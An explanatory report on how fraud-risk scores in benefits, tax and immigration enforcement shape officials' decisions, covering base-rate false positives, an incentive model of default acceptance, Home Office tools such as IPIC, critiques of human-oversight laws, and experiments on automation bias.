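# When a fraud-risk score becomes the decision: default acceptance in welfare, tax and licensing, and how to govern it

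## What a fraud-risk score is and where it enters an official's decision

A fraud-risk score is a number or category that a computer gives to a person or case to express how likely fraud or error is. Benefit agencies, tax authorities and licensing bodies use these scores because they receive far more claims, returns and applications than their staff can examine. Formally, an official usually still makes the decision that harms someone, such as stopping a benefit, raising a tax bill or refusing a licence. It is less certain whether the official's judgment affects that decision once a score is on the file, and this depends a good deal on how the agency uses the score.

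An invented claim shows the usual sequence. A man of 58 loses his job at a warehouse and applies online for a means-tested benefit. He enters his address, rent, savings and bank account. A computer compares these entries with other records and earlier claims, and returns a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency's threshold is 0.75, and any claim that scores above it gets a flag, which sends it to a review queue instead of to payment. Two weeks later an official opens the file. The bank account is three weeks old, and two other claimants have used the same address in the past year. Both facts have innocent explanations, since the man changed banks after a separation and rents a room in a shared house. The official could ring him or ask for a tenancy agreement, but she refuses the claim without doing either. Her refusal is an adverse decision, an official act that harms the person.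 He appeals, sends in the tenancy agreement and wins four months later, but by then he has borrowed money to pay his rent.

An override is an official's choice to depart from the recommendation based on a score. The official would have made one if she had paid the claim despite the flag. Stopping a claim with a low score of 0.10 because the payslip is clearly forged is also an override.

### How agencies make scores

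The simplest scores come from rules that staff write by hand. The rules might add two points for a new bank account and three for an address that appears on another claim, then flag any claim that reaches five. Data matching compares two sets of records and marks the discrepancies. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), matched the names of people receiving Child Benefit against airline passenger data to find parents who seemed to have left the country. The output is the category "possibly abroad" rather than a number, but it serves the same purpose as a score.

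Developers train a model on a large set of past cases, each labelled with its outcome, and the software works out which combinations of characteristics went with fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law-review study of American and foreign systems, contrasts Michigan's unemployment insurance system, which seems to have run on rudimentary rules for comparing data, with Dutch systems that tried to predict what type of person would commit fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a predictive model on requests for advances, which are loans against a claimant's first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and its developers trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests.

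Those outcomes are what officials recorded, which is not quite the same as fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the payment. The department's national statistics divide incorrect payments into fraud, claimant error and official error. DWP guidance on those statistics allows a payment to be classed as fraud if intent is suspected, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Honest mistakes and dishonesty can also look similar in the data. A parent who moves abroad and forgets to tell HMRC produces the same mismatch as one who conceals the move.

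Managers, rather than the model, set the threshold above which a score flags someone. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The number of investigators often determines the threshold. Rotterdam, for example, ranked welfare recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

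### The case for scoring

Benefit agencies lose large sums to fraud and error. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024-25 through fraud and error, or 3.3% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In the United States, Gilman cites official estimates that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, much of it through organised identity theft. Gilman severely criticises fraud algorithms but still concludes that agencies need some defence.

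Agencies cannot check everyone closely. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. It used to require every claimant to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance, which burdened honest claimants too. Using a score to concentrate checks on a small group spares the rest. The DWP assessment reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that an official went on to approve.

Removing the computer does not make selection even-handed either. Gilman recounts how some American states in the 1950s and 1960s, as more Black families became eligible for welfare, raided applicants' homes at midnight to check that single mothers were not living with a man. Staff chose those targets without an algorithm. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article for government accountants, Ugale (2026) observes that examiners tend to look for patterns of fraud they already know, and rely too heavily on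 a risk score when they have one. An agency can at least count the people a score selects, which is harder to do when a caseworker selects them on a hunch.

The direct returns can be modest, though. In a letter to Parliament, Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, said the advances model had led staff to reject around 7,000 high-risk requests in three years and had saved less than £5 million. He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

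### Why most flags can be wrong

A score can be good at finding fraud and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent to begin with. Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The score catches 70% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. All these figures are illustrative, though 2% is close to the 2.2% at which ministers put benefit fraud in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October of that year. (The official figure measures money, whereas the example counts claims.)

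| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Not fraudulent | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,300 flagged cases, 4,900 (about 78%) are false positives, meaning there was no fraud. The 5% error rate produces this many because it applies to a group 49 times larger than the group of fraudsters.

The score in this example is still very useful for choosing which claims to review. A flagged claim is about eleven times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random (22% against 2%), and an agency that reviewed 6,300 random claims would expect to find 126 frauds, compared with 1,400 among the same number of flagged claims. But the score is far too inaccurate to decide claims. An official who refused every flagged claim would wrong 4,900 people, and one who judged every flagged claim correctly would override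 the flag 78% of the time.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more fraud. If it caught only half of the fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of non-fraudulent claims, the agency would have 1,000 true flags and 980 false ones, and 1,000 fraudulent claims would go unflagged.

Agencies seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. DWP's assessment puts the advances model at 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a comparison sample, but the share of wrong flags can't be calculated from that ratio alone. If the sample represents requests in general and 2% of those are fraudulent, fewer than 6% of the flags are right. Schofield concedes that the department has no programme of random enquiries to measure the true proportion of fraudulent requests. The department's own range for fraud and error on advances is £0 to £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5%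 by value. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flags would be right.

### Three uses of a score

When a score is used to choose whom to check, it selects cases for review and an official decides them. The people selected may have to find documents, answer questions and wait, and may never learn why. This burden can fall unevenly before an official has judged any case. In 2024-25 the advances model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, yet officials refused the flagged requests of both groups at about the same rate. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often, so checks on older claimants more often ended without a refusal.

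*Triggering an interim step.* An agency may freeze a payment, or hold back a refund or permit, while it looks into the case. This use is hard to separate from the previous one. The BBC's *Universal Credit* reported that advances with a risky score stay on hold until a civil servant has dealt with them. A hold may delay a loan by only a day, but some holds do far more harm. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an example in which HMRC acted on matches with passenger data. Although the Home Office had advised that the data could not establish residency on its own, HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then wrote to ask for proof that the parent lived in Britain.

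In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing British employment, and removed 12% of the matches on that basis. HMRC found 61% of the remaining claimants ineligible and took the figure as support for immediate suspension, although roughly four in ten had lost their payments without being found ineligible. For the wider rollout from August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The rollout opened 23,794 enquiries. The audit office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out once staff had checked the payroll records. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared in the data never to have returned. Many parents who had travelled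 to Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Under the procedure HMRC had designed, a data match was enough to end a claim if the claimant did not answer. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspends payments.

A hold can also be harder to contest than a final refusal. In *Risky business*, written for the Child Poverty Action Group in April 2022, Stevens reported that a DWP team that reviewed cases with a high fraud risk had suspended 174,000 Universal Credit claims. One MP knew of a constituent who had waited 11 months. A claimant can appeal a decision to end a benefit, but Stevens notes that when DWP refused to lift a suspension, the only remedy was judicial review, a court action against the department.

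*Recommending the final outcome.* The official opens the file and finds "refuse" or "recover £2,300" already proposed. The person may not have been affected yet, but the case now has a default answer. If the agency lets that answer stand unless someone overrides it, this is default acceptance. The official may then do no more than click, and to an outsider the result looks the same as a considered refusal.

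### Telling who decided

The most useful test of whether the official or the score decided a case is whether a different score would have changed the outcome. Suppose the warehouse worker's file held the same documents but the score was 0.20 instead of 0.81. If the official would still have refused, her decision rested on her reading of the evidence. If she would have paid, the score was the de facto decision, regardless of who signed it.

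With a score of 0.20, the claim would never have reached her. In that sense the score affects every refusal that follows a flag, just as a random audit affects everyone it catches. To find out who decided, the test must therefore hold the review constant (the same official, the same file and the same time to read it) and vary only the score. The test is easier to apply to an interim step. HMRC would not have suspended the payment without the data match, and no official had yet weighed the parent's evidence, so the match decided the suspension even where a person later decided the claim.

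An official's signature doesn't show whether the official or the score made the decision, because it would be there in either case. It records who had the power to decide. General assurances don't settle the question either. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick existing claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what staff would have done with the same claim and a different score. High agreement between officials and scores also proves little by itself, since an official who reads the file and agrees produces the same statistic as one who accepts the score without reading the file.

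Nobody can observe both outcomes for a single claim, so the test has to run on groups of cases. DWP's process for reviewing advances comes close to including such a test. Reviewers see no risk rating and do not know that the model sent them a request, and the department mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk. This prevents the rating from swaying reviewers, although they may suspect that most requests in their queue are there for a reason. Consistent with this, reviewers turned down flagged requests from older claimants less often, which they could hardly have done if they refused every flagged request. Hiding the rating also protects DWP's measure of the model's accuracy. DWP counts each refusal as a correct referral, so reviewers who saw the rating and deferred to it would make the model look more accurate.

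## Why accepting the score becomes the easier choice

The official who refused the warehouse worker's claim could have phoned him first. She may have been careless, but the rewards and penalties of her job could have led a careful person to skip the call too. A small model of those incentives shows how, and separates several pressures that critics tend to lump together as rubber-stamping.

### The official's bet

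Suppose an official has a flagged claim in front of her and must either accept the recommendation to refuse it or override the flag and pay. Let q be the chance, as she sees it, that the flag is wrong. G is her benefit from correcting a wrong flag, such as credit from a manager or the satisfaction of having treated someone fairly. B is the blame she will face if she overrides and the claim proves fraudulent, and k is the extra work that overriding takes compared with accepting. She overrides only if

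qG > (1 − q)B + k.

The left side is her expected benefit, and the right side is her expected blame plus the work, which she must do whether or not she is right. Solving for q shows that q must be greater than (B + k) / (G + B).

If G = 2, B = 10 and k = 1 (all values of G, B and k here and below are illustrative), the bar is 11/12, so she must be about 92% sure that the flag is wrong before she overrides it. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, 78% of flags were wrong. An official who knows nothing else about a claim weighs an expected benefit of 1.56 (0.78 × 2) from overriding the flag against an expected loss of 3.2 (0.22 × 10, plus 1), and accepts the flag. Since every flagged claim looks the same to her, she accepts all 6,300 flags and refuses 4,900 honest people. She can do this while correctly believing that each refusal is probably wrong.

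| Benefit (G) | Blame (B) | Extra work (k) | How sure she must be that the flag is wrong | Her choice if 78% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 92% | accept |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% | accept |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 79% | accept |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% | override |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | override |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | even certainty is not enough | accept |

Cutting the blame from 10 to 2 changes her choice even if the extra work remains, but removing only the work does not. However, blame affects her choice only to the extent that she doubts her own judgment, while the extra work is required every time she overrides. Once that work, k, is as large as G, she never overrides, even when she knows the flag is wrong.

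Even with a low bar for overriding flags, an official needs evidence that separates honest claimants from fraudulent ones to make good decisions. With B = 2 and k = 0, an official who knew only the 78% figure would override every flag and pay 1,400 fraudulent claims. Suppose the warehouse worker sends in his tenancy agreement, and honest claimants are three times as likely as fraudulent ones to have such a document. The chance that the flag is wrong rises from 78% to 91%, just short of the 92% the official needs under the first set of figures, so she refuses him despite good evidence in his favour. With the bar at 50%, she would pay him, and could still refuse a claimant whose landlord had never heard of him.

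Gathering evidence also takes effort. Under the first set of figures, even a check that always revealed the truth would be worth only 0.78 to her, because it would have a 78% chance of finding a wrong flag, and correcting one gains her 1 after subtracting the effort of the override. She would therefore skip any check that took as much effort as the override.

If wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as wrongly paying one, it is in the public interest to pay a flagged claim whenever the flag is more likely wrong than right. The official may want much more certainty than that, because she bears the blame for a wrongful payment while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. The same imbalance can make her too lenient with low scores. If she pays a claim that scored 0.10 and it proves fraudulent, she can point to the score, so she has little reason to spend an afternoon checking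 a payslip that looks slightly odd.

### What raises and lowers the bar

Workload mainly affects k. If a manager counts the files an official closes, a twenty-minute call to a landlord leaves the official less time to close other files, whereas accepting the flag closes this one at once. A target for closed files can therefore discourage overrides even if it doesn't refer to them. Missing information has a similar effect, because the official must request the document and keep an ageing case in her name while she waits.

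Sometimes the computer system makes disagreement almost impossible. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, over a border watchlist called Helios. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not amend a record and had to report the error to the owner of the original data. But the Home Office had not set up a dedicated channel for these reports, and it told staff to leave personal information out of them, so the person receiving a report could hardly tell whose record to correct. In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The Home Office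 acknowledged that other errors may have gone unreported because staff did not know how to report them. As a result, officers wrongly detained people for additional checks. Helios is a watchlist rather than a fraud score, but it shows how k can exceed G even when an officer is quite sure that a record is wrong.

Supervisors' expectations affect both B and G. If an official pays a flagged claim that proves fraudulent, the payment is recorded under her name, and her manager can ask why she ignored the flag. She is less likely to be confronted with a wrongful refusal, because the claimant may never appeal, and if he does, a tribunal or another team may handle the case months later. If the error is discovered, she can say that she followed the score. An agency can raise G by telling officials when their refusals fail on appeal, and reduce B by treating a reasonable override as sound work even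 if the claim later proves fraudulent.

Requiring a supervisor's approval raises k, because the official has to write up the case and wait for an answer, but it reduces B, because the supervisor then shares responsibility for the result. An agency that requires a second signature only for overrides also signals to its staff that it regards overriding the score as risky.

Loss of skill changes q, the official's own estimate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hard cases while taking away the routine practice that prepared them. An official who has investigated hundreds of shared addresses can often tell a lodger from an invented tenant. A newcomer who has only worked from a scored queue has less to go on, so her estimate stays close to the average for all flags, and at 78% she accepts the score. HMRC had a similar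 problem with the temporary staff on its Child Benefit enquiries.

Anchoring, the tendency for a number seen early to shift later estimates towards it, also affects q. An official who sees 0.81 at the top of a file may read it as an 81% chance of fraud and review the documents with that figure in mind. But a score need not be a probability, and only 22% of flags in the example were right. If she puts the chance that the flag is wrong at 19%, she will accept it even with the bar at 50%. Better incentives do not correct this, which is one reason to hide the rating from reviewers, as DWP does with advances. Laboratory work on automation bias suggests that computer advice does influence people's judgement, though the strength of the effect varies.

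### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

Agencies rarely release the manuals their staff use to handle fraud flags. The Home Office has released redacted manuals for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends people for immigration enforcement rather than looking for fraud. Its staff face the same choice as the official with the flagged claim, which is whether to accept or reject a computer's proposal to act against someone. One part of IPIC also selects people whose details the Home Office shares with other public bodies, including DWP, which may then stop their benefits. The manuals don't show how often IPIC's recommendations are right.

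The campaign group Privacy International obtained the manuals through freedom of information requests. According to its complaint to the regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), IPIC applies hand-written rules to data such as nationality, criminal record, health markers and barriers to removal. Separate sets of rules cover removals from the country, failed applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, people who have absconded and several other groups. A caseworker opens a recommendation, sees tabs with the person's details, and accepts or rejects the recommendation. Most rules also let her put it on hold briefly, for instance to consult a manager.

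A caseworker must choose a reason from a menu, which includes "reason not listed", to reject a recommendation, but needs no reason to accept one. The manual for removals tells caseworkers who reject a case to update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. Under several sets of rules, staff have 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance. The manual for sharing data with other public bodies tells managers to alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without saying how many is too many.

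Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" that encourage staff to approve recommendations without much scrutiny. In an earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, it asked what would stop officials from doing so when they faced demanding targets and a case backlog. In the model, the menu and the extra updates raise k, and the notice to managers could raise B for a caseworker who hears that rejections attract attention.

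How much these features favour acceptance is uncertain. Choosing an item from a menu takes seconds, and accepting can involve work too. For example, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation that someone report to the Home Office digitally instead of in person still has to set up the arrangement herself. Since k is the work of rejecting minus the work of accepting, it could be small for some actions, or even negative. The menu also has a sensible purpose, according to the manual for removals, which is to find faults in the rules and the data. A run of rejections would be a good reason to inspect a rule. The time limits are harder to interpret. A longer period for changing rejections does not obviously make a caseworker more likely to accept, but it gives colleagues four times as long to reverse a decision that favours the person as to reverse one that goes against him.

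Caseworkers get little instruction on how to review a case. Some manuals tell them to check IPIC against the main case databases. The manual for digital reporting tells them to accept only appropriate recommendations and to confirm that the person's details are correct. The manuals for failed EU Settlement Scheme cases and for people who report to immigration centres give no explicit instruction to review information before a first decision. Yet some recommendations can lead to detention, which requires an official to weigh how soon removal is likely, the danger the person poses and any vulnerability. That judgment takes far longer than clicking to accept a recommendation, and officials have to decide for themselves how much of it to attempt.

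The Home Office's answer appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over how much of the manuals the department could withhold. The department told the ICO that IPIC only recommends cases, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in another system for it to be carried out. The department added that the tool is meant to save the time caseworkers used to spend searching for their next case. The ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, but it was applying freedom of information law and did not examine how well staff reviewed recommendations.

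The Home Office's statement that it has no target for acceptances is relevant, because a target would put strong pressure on officials to accept. But in the model, officials can end up accepting every flag without one if rejecting takes enough extra work or exposes them to enough extra blame. To answer the criticism fully, the Home Office would have to publish how long acceptances and rejections take, and what happens to staff who reject many cases.

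### A tool that cannot recommend removing a tag

The same complaint covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used for quarterly reviews of people who wore GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. The reviews are meant to check that monitoring is still justified. By law, the Home Office must monitor people on bail who face deportation unless doing so would breach their human rights or be impractical.

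A caseworker enters a person's reference number, and the computer fills in part of a form, including a "harm score" based on the offence. The published bail policy divides the scores into five tiers, each with a minimum time on an ankle tag. Someone in the second tier, with a score of at least 400, would typically spend 12 months on the tag and then 30 months on a handheld device that tracks location and requires fingerprint scans several times a day. The caseworker adds information about health, missed appointments and flat batteries, and the tool returns one of two results. Red means the person should keep the ankle tag, and green means they should move to the handheld device. The tool cannot recommend ending monitoring.

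It was easiest for a caseworker to keep someone on the tag and hardest to end monitoring. The manuals told caseworkers to consider whether monitoring was still needed, but Privacy International points out that a caseworker who thought it should end had no recommendation to accept and no ready-made form to fill in. If she agreed with a green result, the tool supplied the wording, including "I have decided it is proportionate". A senior officer had to approve a move to the handheld device, whereas a caseworker who kept someone on the tag apparently received only feedback. If she thought the person's health justified the move, the form also asked her to confirm that someone of sufficient rank had requested it.

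The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, a period when it says it used the tool in every case. Officials ended monitoring in 0.9% of cases, or about 16. Privacy International treats this as evidence of poor review, but it is weak evidence because the legal duty to monitor would keep the figure low even if officials studied every file. The figure also does not measure the override rate, which is how often staff rejected a red or green result.

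The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool saved time. Privacy International disputes this and cites a May 2024 letter in which the Home Office told a tagged man's solicitors that officials had used such a tool in his review. The public copy of the complaint omits the date of that review, so the review may have taken place before August 2023. The January 2025 bail policy still allowed for officials to have such a tool.

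Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025, asking it to investigate both tools and to order the Home Office to stop using them or bring them within the law. It argued that human review was so weak that some decisions were in effect solely automated. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* quoted no confirmation of an investigation from the ICO, and the regulator does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. In October 2026, Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaigners Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using. The law has changed since the complaint. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the current British definition of a solely automated decision depends on whether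 there was meaningful human involvement, which is the point in dispute over IPIC.

### Oversight as permission

The Home Office argues that its tool does not decide, because a caseworker reviews each recommendation. Many governments write the same idea into law. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines whether it is sound. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance and ten concerned two disputed American risk-assessment tools. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, or require "meaningful human review", as a Washington State law on facial recognition does.

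Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Second, a rule that permits a doubtful tool as long as a person oversees it does not make the tool safe if that person cannot oversee it effectively. The rule also lets the agency and its supplier blame the official when something goes wrong.

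In 2019, Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person is formally involved but does little more than rubber-stamp the computer's output. Wagner judges whether that person has real influence by factors such as the time available for each case, their training, their access to information, and their authority to change the result. A caseworker with full authority but only forty seconds per file would have little real influence by these criteria, even though she is formally in charge.

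Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the person nearest to a failure, even when that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

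Officials who take the blame for a system's failures may still find it safer to accept its flags, because they are less likely to be blamed for accepting a wrong flag than for overriding a correct one. Suppose an official would suffer blame of 10 for either a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment, but has only a 5% chance of being held to account for the refusal. Avoiding that risk adds 0.5 to her benefit from correcting a wrong flag. This lowers how likely a flag must be to be wrong before she overrides it from 92% to 88%, so she still accepts one that is 78% likely to be wrong. Years later, an inquiry may blame her for thousands of refusals that were each the safer choice for her at the time.

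The IPIC dispute gives some support to the claim that oversight can legitimise a tool. When Privacy International questioned the system, the Home Office cited the human reviewer, and the ICO accepted that answer without assessing the review. But the ICO was deciding what the Home Office had to disclose, so the case doesn't show that a regulator would accept the same answer in a data protection investigation.

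The failure described in Green's first claim may also be fixable, depending on why officials miss errors. If they miss them because overriding the score is too burdensome, an agency can make it easier. But easier overrides will not help much if officials cannot tell a wrong flag from a right one, or if the score has already shaped how they read the file. The research Green relies on has to separate these causes before anyone can conclude that oversight is hopeless in a particular office.

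Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and win public approval. This puts the burden of proof on the body that chose the tool and controls the staffing, the targets and the design of the screen. Green does not propose banning algorithms from government or leaving decisions to computers. The process would take time, and an agency losing money to organised fraud might reasonably object to a long wait, especially as the officials it relies on in the meantime also make mistakes.

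### When acceptance is deserved

A high acceptance rate may mean that the recommendations are good, although critics of automated tools often treat it as a sign that nobody is checking. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. An official who often overrides a score that is better than her own judgment will make more mistakes, even if she feels she is being conscientious.

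Suppose two offices each handle 6,300 flagged claims and accept 95% of the flags. In the first, 95% of the flags are right, and staff reject exactly the 315 that are wrong, so they refuse no honest claimant. In the second, as in the base-rate example, only 22% of the flags are right. Its staff also reject 315 wrong flags, but they accept another 4,585 that are wrong. An outsider could tell the two offices apart only by finding out how many of the accepted flags were wrong.

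According to Privacy International, the Home Office's own evaluation of the IPIC pilot recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with previous ways of working. The rate could have risen because the screen made rejection tiresome. It could also have risen because the rules worked, since a tool that filters out people with a pending asylum claim should produce fewer unsuitable cases than a caseworker searching by hand. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" as a reason for rejection disproportionately often. They may have wanted to get through the menu quickly, or the menu may have lacked the reasons they needed.

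The rejections are just as ambiguous. Privacy International describes those in the files of one law firm's clients as clear-cut, for example where the person first needed an emergency travel document, and takes this as a sign of superficial review. The incentive model predicts this pattern, since only a flag that is almost certainly wrong would meet the 92% threshold for rejection. A good tool could also produce it if its few mistakes were obvious. Doubtful cases would be more revealing, because an official has to read those files to reach a view.

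Some of IPIC's rules require managers to check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, and they can reverse either kind. But a manager who sees the recommendation and the caseworker's answer before opening the file is influenced by the recommendation in much the same way as the caseworker, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right.

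## What experiments show about officials who are given a score

Researchers can test whether a score changes decisions by giving officials the same files with randomly assigned scores. Most such experiments concern courts, hiring or education rather than fraud, and many use students or paid online workers. Their results apply to a benefit office only to the extent that its work and incentives are similar.

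### One applicant, two scores

The experiment closest to the test of who decided took place at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions round. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one model's score beside each application, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. Using two equally defensible models let the researchers vary the scores without deliberately worsening any applicant's, which would have been unethical.

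The draw made little difference. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five even if the score had no effect (p = 0.21). If officers had simply followed the score, the gap should also have widened as the two scores moved apart. Instead, applicants did better with the higher score when the two were three points apart and worse with it when they were five points apart, which looks like noise. (These comparisons use the admission rates in the paper. For applicants whom the first model scored higher, the plus and minus signs printed beside those rates are reversed.)

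This is good evidence that officers don't rely heavily on the score, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, but officers admit only 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

Admission rates rose steadily with the score on the screen, but this is weak support for the researchers' inference that the scores mattered to decisions. The models learned to predict what officers would decide, so the rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it.

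The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Either way, their situation differed from that of an official handling a flagged claim. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where attention was needed, set no threshold and recommended no outcome. The officers were also experienced and could read recommendation letters that the models had never processed. Lee and colleagues warn that scores may have more influence where an institution rewards mechanical compliance.

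Results from courts are similar. In a randomised trial that Lee and colleagues summarise, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges, too, have wide freedom to disagree with a score.

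### Fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a computer from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) presents the experiment as a case study of human oversight in lending and hiring, and a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes the design. First, 528 people in Germany and Italy played the part of applicants. They added sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to repay.

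The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the same two countries. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done at addition or how much they had repaid. About a third had no advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

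The professionals followed the two models equally often, so the warning did not make them more sceptical. But they followed neither model much. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

Even that weak influence changed who lost out. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also worked against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not remove bias over nationality. Fraud flags could do similar damage even if officials usually thought for themselves. If flags changed the result in only 5% of the 6,300 flagged claims in the earlier example, they would decide 315 claims.

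The Commission's summaries of the experiment can leave opposite impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind it, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements fit the data, but a reader who saw only the later article might think professionals deferred to a biased machine. The conference paper concludes instead that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a computer's advice even when it would help.

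### Do people defer to computers in particular?

Some researchers measure automation bias by testing whether people follow the same advice more when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person. Others test whether people catch the computer's mistakes, and the same official could pass one test but fail the other.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 participants, the second, with 904, or the third, with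 1,345 civil servants.

The null result for automation bias held in every sample, including one made up of officials. It counts against the idea that advice carries special authority because it comes from a computer. It does not show that officials resist bad advice. They would produce the same result if they followed wrong predictions equally often from a computer and a colleague, and claimants would still be wrongly refused.

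Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, also looked at mistakes. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland with an average age of 24, predicted American school pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test. For each pupil they received a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected nearly identical recommendations from the two sources, and told participants that the sources were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants the recommendation became their answer automatically. The other 184 found it already filled in and could change it.

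Those who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time and made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the group that could not intervene. They were slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, changing 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate recommendations, moving them by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

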